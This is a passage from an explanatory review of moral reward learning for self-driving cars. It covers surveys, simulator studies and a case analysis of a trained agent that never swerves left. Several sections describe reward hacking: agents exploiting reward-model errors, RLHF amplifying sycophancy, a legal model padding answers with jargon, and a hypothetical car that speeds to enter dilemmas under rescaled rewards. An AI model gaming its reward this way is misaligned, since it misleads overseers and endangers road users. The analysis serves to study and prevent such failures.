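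Pradhan and colleagues add a third theory, justice, which penalises harming people who are crossing legally. They also put a jaywalker or an animal on the side track. Vote shares couldn't set this agent's credences, because utilitarianism and justice may both recommend saving a larger group of people who are crossing legally. If 80% of voters save that group, the votes don't show how to divide the 0.8 between the two theories.

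The two teams also disagree about which voting rule is better. Pradhan and colleagues prefer variance voting because their Nash agents ignored the number of people at risk, whereas Jasti and colleagues found Nash voting generally better. Neither team tested its agents against an independent standard, such as human judgements of the agents' decisions, that could settle the disagreement.

### The patent application

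*Integrating Human and AI Preferences in Autonomous Vehicles* (Rathore and Griffith, 2026) is a patent application for the whole process. It was filed on 6 November 2025, with Texas State University as the owner, and published on 7 May 2026. Its broadest claim covers collecting human judgements through a "moral machine framework", training a reinforcement learning agent on them to find the preferred action in a dilemma, and executing that action to control an autonomous vehicle. According to the abstract, the agent's decisions would directly govern behaviour such as steering or braking.

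Narrower claims cover turning Bradley-Terry strengths into credences and using those credences in the reward and in a voting mechanism. Others cover a language model that simulates moral reasoning while accounting for demographic differences in people's preferences. That would be risky if the model exaggerated those differences, as GPT-4o did when Kim, Kwon and colleagues asked it to answer as a progressive.

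Publication of the patent application doesn't mean that the patent was granted or that the method works. The agents in the group's three papers all move around small grids, and Pradhan and colleagues name a three-dimensional simulation as their next step. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the votes don't cover speed, risk or weather. Their credences also cover only particular pairs of group sizes, so a car choosing between hitting a cyclist and risking its passenger's life would have no vote share to use.

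## Do judgements about hypothetical dilemmas carry over to real driving?

A car trained on survey judgements will meet situations on real roads that the survey never covered, since traffic seldom looks like a survey dilemma. People may also want something different from what they said in the survey when outcomes are uncertain, when they are in the car themselves, or when the choice is real. Either kind of distribution shift could make a model fail on the road even if it predicts survey answers perfectly.

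### What the dilemmas leave out

A real car can usually brake, unlike the car in a Moral Machine dilemma, and it can only roughly estimate what will happen if it does. Its sensors measure shapes, distances and speeds. A separate program would have to estimate a pedestrian's age from a camera image, and social status would be even harder to estimate.

Krügel's 2024 dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, collects the main objections to using hypothetical dilemmas. Davnall argued in 2020 that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable accident, because of how cars handle when they swerve. Himmelreich argued in 2018 that a car with enough control to choose between victims could probably avoid the accident. Engineers add that sensor readings always contain noise, and some regard work on dilemmas as a waste of resources.

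Braking doesn't remove the need to choose between people. Braking harder protects the people in front but raises the risk of a collision from behind. A car that keeps further from a cycle lane is less likely to hit a cyclist but more likely to hit oncoming traffic. Krügel argues that cars shift small risks between road users like this all the time, and that the ethics of self-driving cars should mainly be about these shifts.

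Moral Machine visitors also never judged the earlier choices, such as how fast to drive, that help decide whether a dilemma arises at all. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second (illustrative figures). From 50 km/h, the car stops in about 21 metres and there is no dilemma. From 60 km/h, it needs about 28 metres to stop, so it reaches the pedestrian at about 24 km/h unless it swerves.

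### Accuracy on dilemmas and unfamiliar states

High held-out agreement on dilemmas doesn't show that a model has learned enough about people's values to score ordinary driving. Suppose we add a term, w × speed, to the additive score from the first section, where w is the weight on speed. In a dilemma, the car is going equally fast whichever option the visitor picks, so the term adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. The model therefore predicts the same choices whether w is −10, 0 or 10.

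Testing on held-out dilemmas can't reveal the right value of w, because the speed term cancels out there too. But an agent trained with w at 10 would learn to speed, and one trained with w at −10 might not move at all. Leaving speed out sets w to 0, which is also a choice, and means that only the terms engineers write by hand would govern speed. A neural network with speed among its inputs would be no better, since its scores for speeds outside its training data would depend on its design and on how its training happened to go.

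The dilemmas also end at the moment of impact. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her as it pulled over. Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe asked 1,138 Americans about a dilemma in which, after one of its two options, the car would stop, call the police and record the accident. The accident was fatal either way, but this conduct substantially changed which option people chose and how moral they thought it was. If a survey leaves out what the car does after the crash, people's answers may therefore depend on what they assume it does.

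### False alarms

One way to limit the damage is to use the learned scores only in true dilemmas rather than in ordinary driving, as Noothigattu and colleagues propose. The car then needs a dilemma detector.

Suppose one driving decision in a billion is a true dilemma, and the detector misfires once in every million ordinary decisions (illustrative figures). Suppose also that it never misses a real one. In a billion decisions, it will report one true dilemma and about 1,000 false ones, so

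share of activations that are false = 1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 99.9%

For a car that makes ten decisions a second, that is one false alarm every 28 hours of driving and one true dilemma every three years of nonstop driving. For even half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could raise a false alarm only once in a billion decisions.

How much this matters depends on what the moral component may do once it has control. If it swerves on a false alarm and one such swerve in 100 kills somebody, the 1,000 false alarms for every true dilemma would cause ten deaths. Even a perfect choice in the true dilemma would save at most five people, the size of the largest Moral Machine group, so the component would kill more people than it could save, however well it had learned the public's preferences. If the component could only brake, false alarms would do less harm, but it would have much less use for those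 preferences. Waiting for matching readings from several sensors would reduce false alarms but would delay the response in an emergency, when time is short.

The one-in-a-billion rate is invented, and the sources Krügel reviews disagree about the true rate. Greene (2016) thinks dilemmas are inevitable once self-driving cars are widespread, although any one car is very unlikely to meet one. Many engineers consider them implausible or extremely rare. None of the driverless taxi incidents Krügel describes involved choosing between victims. In one, a taxi drove on the wrong side of the road to pass unicyclists. Crash records alone would not settle the question, because a true dilemma depends on whether another manoeuvre would have hit someone else. Investigators would have to reconstruct what the car could have done in each case.

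### Judgements when the outcome is uncertain

People may also judge an option differently when its harm is possible rather than certain. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, tested this in three online studies with 1,011 Americans, each of whom judged one dilemma. The first two studies used a runaway trolley heading for five people, with one person on the side track, and varied the chance that the five would escape.

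| Chance that the trolley hits the five | Expected deaths if it stays on course | Share who would divert it to the one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 92% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 91% |
| 20% | 1 | 49% |

Support for diverting the trolley fell gradually between these extremes, at 80% and 50%. This contradicts some critics' prediction that any uncertainty would completely change people's judgements.

The last row is especially useful for a reward model. Diverting the trolley kills one person for certain, and a 20% chance of killing five also comes to one expected death. Respondents split almost evenly between the two options, so multiplying the number of deaths by their probability works quite well here as a rough guide to the group's view, though not necessarily to any individual's.

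In the third study, a self-driving car with no passengers had to pass between five road workers and a single worker. The chance of hitting the single worker was always 1%, while the chance of hitting the five ranged from 1% down to 0.2%. The answers were virtually the same as with the trolley, and when the two chances were equal, 90% of respondents put the single worker at risk. Judgements about near-certain death therefore carried over to small risks, at least with regard to the number of people involved.

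*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, a car could stay in its lane or swerve, and either action might hit another road user. Respondents' preferences varied considerably with the probabilities when these were known, and varied less when they were unknown. Respondents tended to regard staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when it didn't minimise the expected loss.

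These results are compatible, because Krügel and Uhl's road workers stood on both sides of the car and neither option was an obvious default. Visitors to the Moral Machine also couldn't choose an emergency stop, because the car's brakes had failed, and they had only a weak preference for staying on course. A penalty for swerving fitted to their answers would probably be too small for a car that can brake, so the car would swerve more often than people want.

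In the second experiment, the car had already hit someone. This bad outcome affected respondents' verdicts on swerving more than their verdicts on staying in the lane and stopping, which is another reason for surveys to state how likely a crash was.

The severity of harm matters as well as its probability. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, people became more likely to save pedestrians at the driver's expense as the risk to the pedestrians rose. People made that choice even when the pedestrians' risk was lower than the driver's.

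Krügel and Uhl (2024), in a paper also titled *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, tested a situation closer to ordinary driving. They showed a representative online sample of 1,807 people in Germany pictures of a self-driving car travelling between two other road users. Participants used a slider to set the car's position in 99 steps. Moving the car closer to one road user raised the chance of hitting that one, and the overall chance of a collision was lowest exactly in the middle.

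On average, participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, and moved further towards it as the difference in numbers grew. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant. A follow-up study confirmed that participants knew the middle position led to the fewest accidents, so they were deliberately accepting more collisions to make them less harmful. Cars have to position themselves around other road users constantly, and this kind of data gives engineers a distance to use rather than a choice between two outcomes.

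### Approving of a car and buying one

Participants in the Moral Machine judged what a car should do, but people may want something else from a car they own. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) were the first to measure the difference. According to Krügel, they ran six online surveys about a car that could either hit pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passengers. In several versions, the number of pedestrians ranged from 1 to 100.

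Respondents considered a swerve more moral the more pedestrians it would save. This held even when they imagined themselves or a relative in the car, although their approval was then much lower. But they were far less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them. They wanted other people to use such cars but preferred to own one that protected its passengers at all costs.

Training a car on what people approve of can therefore produce one that many of them wouldn't buy. Purchase intentions aren't obviously a better target, since the pedestrian the car might hit has no say in the purchase. A designer can defend either target, but can't use survey approval as evidence that customers will accept the car.

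Self-interest seems to matter less when the stakes are lower. In the German slider study, it made no difference whether participants imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, and they accepted some risk to themselves to reduce the chance of a worse accident. Krügel finds this surprising given the 2016 results, but the earlier surveys asked about certain death and about spending money, whereas moving a slider changes a small risk and costs the participant nothing.

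Who is driving also affects the judgement. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* compared people who imagined being a car's occupant, a pedestrian or an observer. For a self-driving car, swerving became more acceptable once two lives were at risk instead of one, and the three groups judged fairly alike. For a human driver, acceptability did not rise significantly until three lives were at risk among those imagining themselves as occupants, and four among observers and pedestrians. Researchers who collect judgements of human drivers can't assume they apply to a machine.

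### Virtual roads

A driving simulator can add moving traffic and time pressure without endangering anyone. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put people on an immersive virtual road and fitted models to their choices. They argue that moral behaviour depends so much on context that a model for cars should match decisions people make in the same context.

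*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews simulator studies in which drivers had to decide which of two obstacles to hit. Like Moral Machine visitors, the drivers tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Pavements and crossings could change how willing they were to sacrifice a life. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) found that people would drive onto a pavement if this saved more lives, and that a surprising number would sacrifice themselves.

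Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) give the most direct test of whether the format of a dilemma affects people's choices, in *How does the method change what we measure?* They ran two studies with six conditions that differed in how abstract the scene was, whether it appeared in virtual reality, and whether participants had to decide quickly. None of these differences strongly affected the choices, and the researchers concluded that the methods measure very similar things. This is good evidence that text and pictures are adequate for collecting forced choices about traffic dilemmas.

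Results from trolley problems outside traffic are less reassuring, because people tend to choose the option with fewer victims more often in virtual reality than on paper. Drivers in a simulator also know that nobody will get hurt, which removes the most important part of a real dilemma.

### Real choices about mice

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave people a choice they had reason to believe was real. One at a time, 192 students entered a laboratory with an electroshock machine and two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, and the researchers told the students this immediately afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same set-up and said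 whether they would press the button.

Students who only imagined the choice were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone as those who faced it. An error of this size would matter for a reward. Suppose 30% of people refuse to act in a survey but only 15% would refuse in reality (invented figures that keep the ratio of two). The Bradley-Terry model turns the survey result into a score difference of ln(70/30), about 0.85, in favour of acting, and the real refusal rate into ln(85/15), about 1.7. Most people choose to act in both cases, but the learned difference is about half as large as it should be, so a competing safety term could outweigh it.

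Bostyn and colleagues also cite an experiment by FeldmanHall and others (2012), in which people were more willing to harm someone for money when the choice was real. In both experiments, people who only imagined the situation overstated their reluctance to cause harm. It would be a mistake to base a general correction for hypothetical judgements on these results, because saving four mice from a shock and earning money are very different motives, and neither experiment involved driving.

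The mouse study also tested whether people's answers to written dilemmas predict what they will do. All the students had rated ten standard dilemmas, and their ratings predicted their answers to the written mouse dilemma but not whether they pressed the real button. Personality measures that usually correlate with answers to written dilemmas didn't predict the real choice either.

Several psychologists disputed that result, and *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019) replies to them. Evans and Brandt pointed out that finding a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in the other doesn't prove that the links differ. When they compared the links directly, the difference wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets accept this but note that the comparison had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference, while the real-choice group was large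 enough to give a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the written group. Evans and Brandt calculated that the data make it 3.5 times more credible than before that the links are identical. Bostyn and Roets calculated a factor of 5.1 for the opposite view, that written answers predict written choices better than real ones. They consider neither figure strong enough to settle the matter.

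There is some evidence that hypothetical answers do predict behaviour. Plunkett and Greene combined each student's ratings of the two options into one measure and found an only marginally significant link with the real choice. The original ratings also predicted how long students took to decide in the laboratory, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. Hypothetical answers therefore reflect something about how a person experiences a real dilemma, even if they predict poorly what the person does.

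For a reward fitted to pooled answers, the difference between the two groups matters more than this dispute, because the reward doesn't need to predict individuals' choices. However, the students in the written group answered immediately after ten other dilemmas, while the others had a gap of one to two weeks, and this may have affected their answers. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that they had already compared real and imagined choices. According to Bostyn and Roets, those experiments involved taking away benefits, such as donated meals, instead of inflicting harm, which might explain why some results differed.

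It is also unclear whether a car should copy what people do under pressure. Białek and two colleagues, also replying to the mouse study, observed that few people ever face such a dilemma but everyone judges those who do. Engineers decide in advance how a car will behave, and the public then judges its behaviour. If the aim is a car that behaves acceptably to people, their judgements may be better training data than what they do under pressure, provided the survey describes the real situation.

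### Judging everyday driving

A group at North Carolina State University collects judgements about ordinary driving. The researchers built seven scenarios in virtual reality and hoped to get ratings from thousands of people. They planned to eventually turn these ratings into driving algorithms (James, 2023, *NCSU researchers ditch 'trolley problem' to help autonomous vehicles make moral decisions*). Veljko Dubljević, a senior member of the group, argues that small decisions lead to the big ones. For example, someone who runs a red light at 20 miles per hour over the limit may then have to choose between swerving into traffic and crashing.

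The scenarios follow the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, a theory that people judge conduct by these three factors. For driving, the agent is the driver's character and intentions, the deed is whether the driver obeys traffic rules, and the consequence is how the trip turns out. Each can be good or bad, so every scenario has eight versions.

Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tested the method on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read one version of two stories and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is late for the school run and reaches a yellow light. The parent stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. The average ratings for this story were:

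| Parent | Speeds up | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Caring | 4.6 | 7.8 |

All three factors had a significant effect, and the deed had the largest across both stories. Philosophers gave each factor roughly the same weight whether they favoured rules, outcomes or good character. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?*, Dubljević concludes from this agreement that "we can generalize the findings."

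That conclusion goes too far. Only 37 of the philosophers fell into the group that favours rules, so the study could easily have missed a difference. In the other story, about a man taking a cat to the vet, the factors explained about 8% of the variation in ratings, compared with 49% for the school run, and Pflanzer and colleagues dropped the vet story from their later tests. The validation therefore rests largely on the school-run story, which involves a single yellow light.

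The group's next study, published in September 2026, shows how easily the ratings change. Cecchini and colleagues gave slightly adapted versions of the same two stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read them, and the rest watched them as short computer-generated videos. The table shows how many points each good feature added to the rating.

| Feature | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good driver instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
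| Rule kept instead of broken | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rule higher than drivers who kept it. The 2025 study found the opposite with nearly the same text and similar participants. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, though readers may have seen the violations as minor technicalities. An engineer who fitted a reward to the 2025 ratings would train a car to stop at yellow lights, while one who used the 2026 text ratings would train it to speed up.

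The ethicists' preferred moral theories again made no significant difference, this time with about 145 people in each group, which strengthens the earlier finding of agreement. But presentation had a large effect, which earlier work on forced choices in traffic dilemmas had not found. Vivid details in a video may affect a rating from 1 to 10 more than they affect a choice between two deaths.

In a second study, 146 students without training in moral philosophy watched versions of five stories on a 360-degree screen. All three factors had the expected effect on what the students personally found acceptable. A good driver raised their ratings by 3.3 points, keeping the rule by 0.9 and avoiding a collision by 0.7.

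These data fill some of the gaps in the Moral Machine. They cover decisions that drivers make every day, before any dilemma arises. Respondents rate one action at a time, so they can call two options equally acceptable. The data also show that people care about more than the number of casualties.

However, the driver's character, the strongest factor, is of little use to a policy, which compares actions that the same car could take at the same moment. If character adds the same number of points to every action, it cancels out, as speed did in the dilemmas. In the school-run ratings, character did change how much stopping was worth, from 1.8 points for an abusive parent to 3.2 for a caring one, but stopping was better for both. A car would have to choose by the ratings for deeds and consequences, but in the 2026 study one of these changed sign between text and video and the other almost disappeared.

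Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car could express something like character through its driving style, for example by braking gently or giving way at junctions. This character would depend on the car's actions and could also affect its choices. But their participants judged people who mistreated a child or hated a stray dog, so the ratings don't show how much anyone values gentle braking. The researchers acknowledge that such strong cues may have distracted participants from everything else.

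Every driver in the stories was human, and participants judged the driver's conduct after learning how the trip ended. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that a car has to decide based on the risk, before the outcome is known, and that people may call an unlucky driver reckless for a decision they would excuse in a lucky one. The worst outcome in the stories was a minor accident. Pflanzer and colleagues cite earlier research outside traffic in which the three factors had different effects at low and high stakes, so these ratings probably don't extend to fatal accidents.

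A better survey could put a self-driving car in the same everyday situations, state the chance and severity of a collision, and ask people to rate the car's possible manoeuvres. The German slider study did much of this for a car's position in its lane. None of these studies has done it for speed, following distance or braking, which largely determine whether a car ends up in a dilemma.

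## How can training on a learned moral reward produce behaviour nobody wanted?

Even a survey that described ordinary driving well would not guarantee good behaviour. A bad policy can have three causes:

- The raters reward something other than the standard the designers had in mind.
- The reward model misreads the raters.
- Training exploits the reward model's errors.

Each cause needs a different remedy. If the raters' moral standard differs from the designers', the designers must ask a different question, find other raters or change their own minds. If the reward model predicts the raters' judgements poorly, it needs more comparisons or a better design. If the agent exploits errors in the reward model, the designers need to put limits on training or collect new judgements of what the agent has learned to do.

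One cause can also lead to another when an agent exploits a reward model's mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a chatbot's reward model that mistakenly learned from its data to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A chatbot trained on those scores could earn high rewards by apologising constantly.

### The Ethical Decision Head

The most detailed driving example is the Ethical Decision Head, which Mbrice and colleagues presented in August 2026. It takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Its reward is the mix described earlier, weighted 0.7 for the learned score and 0.3 for a hand-written safety term.

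The team wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. A set of written rules, the codebook, defines the "utilitarian" answer as the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. That answer is to swerve left in 100 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40.

Two raters from a college population, neither trained in ethical theory, compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethically appropriate one. The team fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to their choices, then trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Training lasted 2 million decisions, or about 12,500 for each of the 160 training scenarios if they came up equally often.

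The trained agent matched the codebook on 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the team trained the agent directly on a reward from the environment instead of human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to minimising casualties, and that the agent learned this preference faithfully. They rule out a fault in the training software because a second agent, trained on a "Kantian" standard, succeeded. But the correct Kantian answer was to stay on course in every scenario, so a program could learn it while ignoring its input and never swerving left.

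### Omission bias

The inaction explanation relies on omission bias, a tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), discussed in *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that people became more reluctant to vaccinate when a vaccine's risks were ambiguous. A rater with this bias might prefer that a car stay on course and kill three people rather than swerve and kill one.

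Training could turn a mild bias into a fixed rule. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this effect in chatbots that agree too readily with their users. A bias in the raters' comparisons can enter the learned reward, and training then makes the biased behaviour more common. After training, the Ethical Decision Head always takes its most probable action, so a 55% preference for staying on course could lead it to stay on course every time.

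Ordinary dilemmas can't show whether a rater has omission bias. *Beyond Trolleyology* points out that the option that saves more people usually requires action, so someone who rejects it may be following a rule against killing or may just be reluctant to act. The article suggests a variant of the trolley problem in which a man is about to fall in front of the trolley, and his death would save five others. Someone who follows moral rules would grab his arm to stop the fall, while someone with omission bias would do nothing and would also refuse to push him in the original version.

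Lee and colleagues used the same idea to test eight language models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend either waits to be told to put down an injured deer or will do it unless someone objects. Doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes in the two versions, so a model that recommends it both times is biased towards inaction itself. The rate of such answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.0 Flash also recommended acting in both versions 23% of the time, so its low rate of omission bias didn't make it consistent.

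Those rates are higher than they would be on typical cases, because the researchers selected scenarios that divided a panel of simulated philosophers. They also didn't test people, but the design would suit a driving survey. In one version, the car is heading for three people and could swerve into one. In the other, it is already swerving towards the one and could steer back towards the three. A rater who wants fewer deaths would intervene only in the first version, and a rater with omission bias would intervene in neither.

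Mbrice and colleagues didn't run this check, and other research gives little reason to expect a strong omission bias about self-driving cars. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants considered actions that spared the most lives more justifiable than others, whether a person or a machine was driving. Moral Machine visitors had only a weak preference for staying on course. Two raters could still differ from the crowd, and how they decided may matter. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) found across seven studies that people's choices depended on their perspective, and that deciding intuitively moved them towards deontological answers.

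### The missing left swerve

The agent never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, but it did swerve right. This doesn't fit a general aversion to swerving, because raters who disliked intervening should have marked down swerves in both directions.

Swerving left was correct in half of the scenarios, so an agent that never swerves left must depart from the codebook in at least half of them. Mbrice and colleagues report departures in about half of the scenarios. Never swerving left could therefore account for nearly all of these departures.

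The test result also supports this. If the 40 test scenarios had the same mix of answers as the full set, the correct action was to swerve left in 20, stay on course in 12 and swerve right in 8. The agent's 42.5% accuracy means it got 17 scenarios right, none of them by swerving left. It would then have been right in 17 of the 20 scenarios that didn't call for a left swerve, including at least five of the eight that called for a right swerve. Apart from its failure to swerve left, it would have been fairly good at minimising casualties.

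Self-sacrifice doesn't explain the result either. The codebook counts only pedestrians, so a car that killed its passengers to spare pedestrians would usually comply with the codebook. A rater who wanted to protect passengers would be more likely to disagree with it. Inaction and self-sacrifice also tend to require different manoeuvres, so an explanation that allows either one could fit almost any choice.

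The raters may have considered swerving left reckless because, in countries that drive on the right, it can take a car into oncoming traffic. That would be a judgement about danger, and the fault would lie with a codebook that left it out.

The reward model may also have fit the raters' judgements poorly. Mbrice and colleagues don't report how many comparisons the raters made, but the training settings suggest that the model was trained on few. It was updated once every 50 iterations, using 32 comparisons each time. If an iteration means one batch of 2,048 decisions, the run had about 977 iterations and 19 updates. That comes to about 600 comparisons, not counting an initial warm-up, for a model that has to score three actions across 40 features.

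A temporary error in the reward model could have had a lasting effect on the agent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest version of its analysis, an action's pull on the policy equals its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The illustrative numbers below are for a case where swerving left is best but the agent has already learned to avoid it.

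| Action | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 60% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Swerve left | 5% | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Swerve right | 35% | 0.0 | −0.35 | −0.12 |

Staying on course has half the reward of swerving left, but it pulls the agent's policy nearly three times as strongly because the agent tries it much more often. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre action can delay learning in this way for an arbitrarily long time. They also show that an error in the reward can help if it makes a mediocre action less rewarding, which steers the agent away from it.

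The Ethical Decision Head trained its policy and its reward model together. Early comparisons could have taught the agent to avoid swerving left, and later ones might have corrected the reward model's score for swerving left without getting the agent to do it again. PPO's small bonus for varied choices works against this effect but may have been too weak to prevent it. The agent trained without human feedback did learn to swerve left, so a problem with PPO alone can't fully explain why the agent trained with feedback didn't.

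In a figure caption, Mbrice and colleagues attribute the agent's behaviour to the reward model overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences, but in their discussion they say the behaviour was not the result of model failure. In the figure, the learned reward levels off while performance measured against the codebook keeps falling. This looks like overoptimisation, but the same thing would happen if the raters' preferences differed from the codebook's standard and the agent learned those preferences perfectly.

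### How much the accuracy figures show

With only 40 test scenarios, 17 correct answers give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 58%. That range includes the 30% an agent would get on the full set by always staying on course, the 33% expected from random guessing, and the 50% it would get by always swerving left.

The 90.3% figure can't come from one pass over the same 40 scenarios, because 36 correct answers would be 90.0% and 37 would be 92.5%. It also doesn't match a whole number of correct answers out of 160 or 200. It may be an average over many decisions during training, and it is a peak, the highest of many readings. So the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The difference between the agents is probably still real, because the one trained without human feedback chose all three actions in proportions close to the codebook's.

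*Better Call Reward* (2026) makes a more informative comparison by testing a language model for legal reasoning on the same 320 held-out questions before and after reinforcement learning. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Over the same training, its answers became longer and included more citations and legal jargon. Publishing the Ethical Decision Head's results in the same way, scenario by scenario, would show whether anything went wrong besides the missing left swerve.

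### Runs that would separate the causes

Removing the human feedback removed the raters, the reward model and the training on learned scores all at once, so that run can't show which of them failed. The following checks could identify the source of the failure.

| Check | How to interpret it |
|---|---|
| Count how often the raters preferred a left swerve when it hit the fewest pedestrians. | If they rarely did, the agent may have learned their view. If they usually did, a later stage lost it. |
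| Compute the learned score of all three actions in all 200 scenarios. | If the raters favoured left swerves but the scores don't, the reward model misread them. |
| Add the safety term to those scores and find the best action in each scenario. | If left swerves now disappear, the safety term is responsible. If they often come out best, training failed to find them. |
| Replace the raters' choices with choices generated from the codebook, and train again. | If the agent still never swerves left, the raters aren't needed to explain it. |
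| Swap left and right in every scenario and comparison, and train again. | If the agent now avoids swerving right, the cause is in the data. If it still avoids swerving left, the software is suspect. |
| Repeat the original training from several random starting points. | If the missing action varies between runs, the cause is probably unstable training. |

The first three checks need no new training if the team kept its data and its reward model. They are possible because each scenario is a single decision, so 600 scores cover all the feedback the learned reward can give the agent on these scenarios. The next section covers tests that can catch a faulty reward before anyone trains an agent on it.

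A single choice between three actions also gives the agent little room to exploit the reward, since it can't invent a new manoeuvre or change the situation to its advantage. Mbrice and colleagues intend to extend the system to multi-step decisions, where the agent could do both.

### An agent that gains by entering dilemmas

Suppose the raters, the reward model and the training algorithm all work perfectly. Suppose also that a dilemma has two possible outcomes, which score −3 and −1, and that a safe drive scores 0. The agent should avoid the dilemma if it can and otherwise choose the outcome that scores −1.

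Now suppose an engineer rescales the learned scores, as Mbrice and colleagues do, using the average and standard deviation from dilemmas only. The average is −2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the scores become −1 and +1. Safe driving never went through the reward model, so it still scores 0.

| Outcome | Original score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, worse choice | −3 | −1 |
| Dilemma, better choice | −1 | +1 |
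| Safe drive | 0 | 0 |

The better choice still leads by 2 points, so every test on dilemmas gives the same result as before. But a dilemma followed by the better choice now scores higher than a safe drive. Suppose driving fast leads to a dilemma on 10% of trips and driving slowly never does. With the original scores, fast driving scores an average of 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 per trip, so the agent slows down. With the rescaled scores, the average is +0.1, so the agent speeds up, even though nobody rewarded speed.

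Shifting every option's score by the same amount is harmless in a single decision. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about systems that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. The Ethical Decision Head's test scenarios all begin inside a dilemma, so rescaling can't teach the agent to seek one out, but it could if the same code were moved to a full driving simulation.

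The result depends on which cases the engineer includes in the average. With 98 safe steps and one of each dilemma outcome, the average would be −0.04. Subtracting it would put safe driving ahead at 0.04 and the better dilemma outcome at −0.96. It is simpler to divide the scores by their spread without subtracting anything, which keeps safe driving at 0 and every harm below it. Comparisons between dilemmas can't determine this zero point, for the reasons given in the section on reward numbers.

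### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to a policy with high regret, which here means that the policy earns much less true reward than the best possible one. This can happen because training the policy changes which cases matter.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a system that has three possible outputs. Before training on the reward, the system produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward combines acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the third output has, so the third output scores highest.

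Among the system's original outputs, higher rewards tend to go with higher acceptability, so the reward would look useful in a test. But training the system to fully maximise the reward would lower average acceptability from about 0.74 to 0.4, a regret of 0.5 compared with always producing the most acceptable output. In a driving project, the rare output with the highest reward could be a manoeuvre that raters hardly ever saw.

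The largest error can therefore matter more than the average one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies systems that generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest learned reward. It derives an upper limit on their regret that grows with the largest error in the reward model.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how far an agent can safely move away from familiar behaviour. They begin with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a substitute reward, or proxy, that correlates with the true reward while the agent follows that policy. If the correlation is r and the agent does nothing that the base policy never does, then

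true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of different situations and actions.

Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If D is 4, the lower limit is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen, although the formula doesn't predict that it did.

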